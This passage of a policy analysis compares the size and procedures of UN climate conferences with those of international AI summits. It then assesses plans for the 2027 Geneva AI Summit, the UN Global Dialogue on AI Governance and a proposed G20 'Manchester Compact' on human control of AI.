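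About twenty times as many people attended in Dubai as in Berlin, but the number of parties less than doubled. Most of the growth came from companies, campaigners, journalists and officials' guests, and from the pavilions countries built to advertise their policies and industries. The negotiators met in separate rooms, many of them closed to observers. As at the AI summits, a visitor could attend the whole event without hearing governments negotiate.

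Governments still reached agreements at large climate conferences. They concluded the Paris Agreement at a meeting three times the size of Kyoto's, and first called for a move away from fossil fuels at the largest conference of all. The negotiations had their own institutions and procedures, which no host could replace with an exhibition. A permanent secretariat keeps the texts, officials meet in Bonn every June to prepare them, and unfinished items go on to the next conference. The AI summits have nothing comparable. The staff and interim meetings that Velasco and colleagues propose may therefore matter more to the depth of an agreement than the division into tracks.

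Growth strained smaller delegations. Brazil registered about 3,000 people for Dubai, whereas a poor country may send a handful who must choose between several negotiations at the same hour. A busy second track at an AI summit would compete with the negotiations for the same few officials.

### Copenhagen's small group

Copenhagen came closest to putting a small negotiating group inside a large event. With the official talks stuck, a group of 25 to 30 leaders drafted an accord, and the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa then settled its last points among themselves. When the accord reached the full conference, Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu, Venezuela and a few others objected, partly because they had not helped write it. The parties decide by consensus because they have never agreed on voting rules, so they could only "take note" of the accord, a phrase that governments later used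 throughout the New Delhi declaration.

The venue held about 15,000 people, but far more had registered, and the organisers sharply cut campaigners' access as the heads of government arrived.

A year later in Cancún, with less than half as many people, the Mexican hosts consulted widely and the parties adopted much of the same content. The small group's bargain had needed a second meeting and a fairer procedure to gain general consent, which supports Chatham House's order of events. The warning is milder for Track 1, whose members could publish their text without anyone else's consent, though they could not then present it as the world's agreement.

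Governments also made more use of small meetings held well before the conference. Since 2010 Germany has invited some 40 ministers each year to the Petersberg Climate Dialogue, where they can try out compromises without making decisions. Most governments also submitted national climate plans before the Paris conference, much as leaders brought pledges known as "house gifts" to the nuclear security summits. This left fewer questions to settle while the 30,000 people at the conference waited.

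Many people close to the UN climate talks still want smaller conferences. In April 2024 Simon Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, said he would like future conferences to shrink, since bigger was not necessarily better. That November the Club of Rome, an international think tank, published an open letter from scientists and former officials, including Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general. They called the conferences "no longer fit for purpose" and asked for smaller, more frequent meetings and stricter rules on who could host.

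Shrinking the fair, however, is a different reform from shrinking the negotiation. Poor and low-lying countries value the climate conferences because they have the same formal say there as large emitters. A host could halve the number of badges without affecting that right, but limiting the negotiation to twenty large emitters would remove it.

### Geneva: ministers, a small budget and a fair next door

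The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition and conference centre, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a web page by the Swiss communications office, BAKOM. The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, in charge of carrying out its plans.

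Switzerland will mainly invite ministers responsible for AI rather than heads of state or government, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* adds that countries that have already hosted a summit will receive invitations, and that Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, presented the format as a way to have "concrete" discussions. But Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* reports that the government dropped a leaders' meeting to save money.

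Both reasons may be true. A ministers' summit loses less than it might seem, since ministers in Seoul wrote the most detailed government text of the series. Geneva's police should also have fewer roads to close without dozens of heads of state attending. However, a minister of technology cannot trade a concession on AI for one on energy or tariffs.

BAKOM says the summit will bring together governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society, but gives no participant numbers, guest list or selection criteria. In July NDTV still expected "world leaders". It is therefore too early to say whether the ministerial meeting will have 30 countries or 100, and the number will matter a good deal for its text.

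The budget suggests a modest event. Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at around 6 million Swiss francs. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council had expected no additional cost, with the money coming from existing budgets, outside contributions and sponsors. Six million francs would be 6,000 francs each for 1,000 delegates, but only 10 francs for each of New Delhi's 600,000 attendances.

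Companies are to pay part of the bill, so the government has also published a rule that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover other things a sponsor might want, such as a place on a panel, a seat at dinner or an event of its own. The industry association digitalswitzerland is an official partner and plans a "major global side event", according to its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

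The Swiss are leaving the large audience mostly to another event, AI for Good. NDTV reports that the summit will run back-to-back with it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has organised AI for Good every year since 2017 to show uses of AI, and Switzerland co-hosts it. Visitors who want demonstrations and pavilions can go there, so the summit's organisers do not have to build a second Expo or clear one of visitors before the ministers arrive.

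AI for Good already has rules on who pays. For 2026, ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) lists free entry for government delegations, UN agencies, civil society delegations and anyone under 18. Non-governmental organisations accredited to the UN in Geneva could claim two passes each, students paid half price, and universities that belong to the ITU received a 25 per cent discount. The United States, China and Malawi planned national pavilions, though neither the United States nor China had one at the New Delhi Expo.

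This is in effect a two-track format spread over neighbouring events, and it should avoid a repeat of the worst scenes in New Delhi. But a pass to AI for Good does not give entry to the summit. Unless the organisers connect the two programmes, campaigners who attend only AI for Good will be in much the same position as the start-up founders who were at Station F during the Paris plenary.

The planned connection is a series of earlier events called "Road to Geneva", which BAKOM describes as open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) reports suggestions for such a process that the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace gathered that spring. Respondents wanted events in several regions and languages, structured online participation and a way for citizens to contribute. They also asked the organisers to be open about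 how they set the agenda, choose participants and use what people tell them. This openness is the most important request for legitimacy, because the French and Indian consultations failed on that point.

### What Switzerland wants from the meeting

Rösti wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further at the UAE's summit in 2028, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen*, but he said, "I don't want to promise too much." Carrying a text forward would be new for the series, in which each host has started its own. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, described the UAE as a partner for the Geneva summit when he announced it, according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. The arrangement resembles the troika in the Oxford memo, though nothing obliges the UAE to keep the Swiss wording.

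The host's priorities suggest a cautious text. Rösti wants minimal regulation and would leave much of the rule-making to companies. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel 2027* (2026) reports that he told a business audience in September that the summit's most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. France had a similar goal for its summit.

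Swissinfo reported that members of every group in the lower house of the Swiss parliament want the Geneva summit to centre on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent. A separate motion from Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues asked the government to use the summit to start work on a legally binding agreement on severe risks. The government rejected the motion but shared part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

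The government has been more receptive to a cross-party motion that asks for greater ambition and matching funds. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who backs the motion, writes in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government now recommends accepting it. Andrey wants Geneva to produce more than a group photo, and suggests that Switzerland's national institute for cybersecurity testing could become an independent laboratory for AI models. Switzerland could promise that on its own, and the commitment would be firmer than anything 90 governments are likely to sign together.

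On present plans, Geneva will probably produce a somewhat more precise text than New Delhi did, because ministers will negotiate it and Rösti wants governments to keep working on it in 2028. A binding agreement or a shared limit on risk is unlikely, because the summit lasts two days and its host favours light rules. The summit's claim to legitimacy will depend on how participants are chosen, which remains the least developed part of the plan.

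### The UN dialogue and the Manchester Compact

The widest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states. Its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The New Delhi summit had drawn delegations from just over 100. The Geneva meeting shared a week at Palexpo with AI for Good and a UN forum on the information society, as the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Geneva AI Governance Week* had announced.

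The UN General Assembly set the dialogue up to exchange views and experience, so it should not produce deep commitments. Its strength is that no host decides which countries matter, but that does not settle who speaks in it. Rösti, speaking there for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, called for processes that genuinely include groups other than governments and said the UN should set an example in its own practices.

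Velasco and colleagues want their series to complement the UN dialogue, with aligned dates and shared information. With that much coordination, the UN could provide the broad forum, and Track 2 would have less to do. A small group of AI powers could bring its draft to the dialogue, hear objections from 170 countries and revise the draft before signing. No government has yet proposed this procedure, which would give the agreement the legitimacy of the wide meeting without allowing every state a veto.

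The British government is trying a different small group, the G20. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

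The G20's members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Twelve of these 21 members are on the Oxford memo's list for Track 1, including the United States and China. The other nine, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union, provide much of the regional balance that the list lacks. The G20 also has sherpas, a yearly leaders' summit and a rotating host, so Britain does not have to invent a format.

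In a group of 21, one reluctant member can still hold back a consensus text. The principle that humans must stay in control is general enough for almost any government to sign. Disclosure and independent checks are harder to agree on, because somebody has to decide which incidents companies must report and to whom, and who may examine their models. The American government supported the New Delhi declaration after its delegation had rejected centralised global oversight, so independent checks by national bodies have a better chance of being agreed than an international inspectorate.

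If the G20's leaders adopted the compact, it would have more political weight than a ministers' text but fewer signatories than the New Delhi declaration. More than 170 UN members would have no seat of their own, though the African Union and the EU would speak for many of them. G20 leaders usually meet in the autumn, so British negotiators could use the Geneva ministers' meeting in June to find out which of the four subjects will meet resistance.
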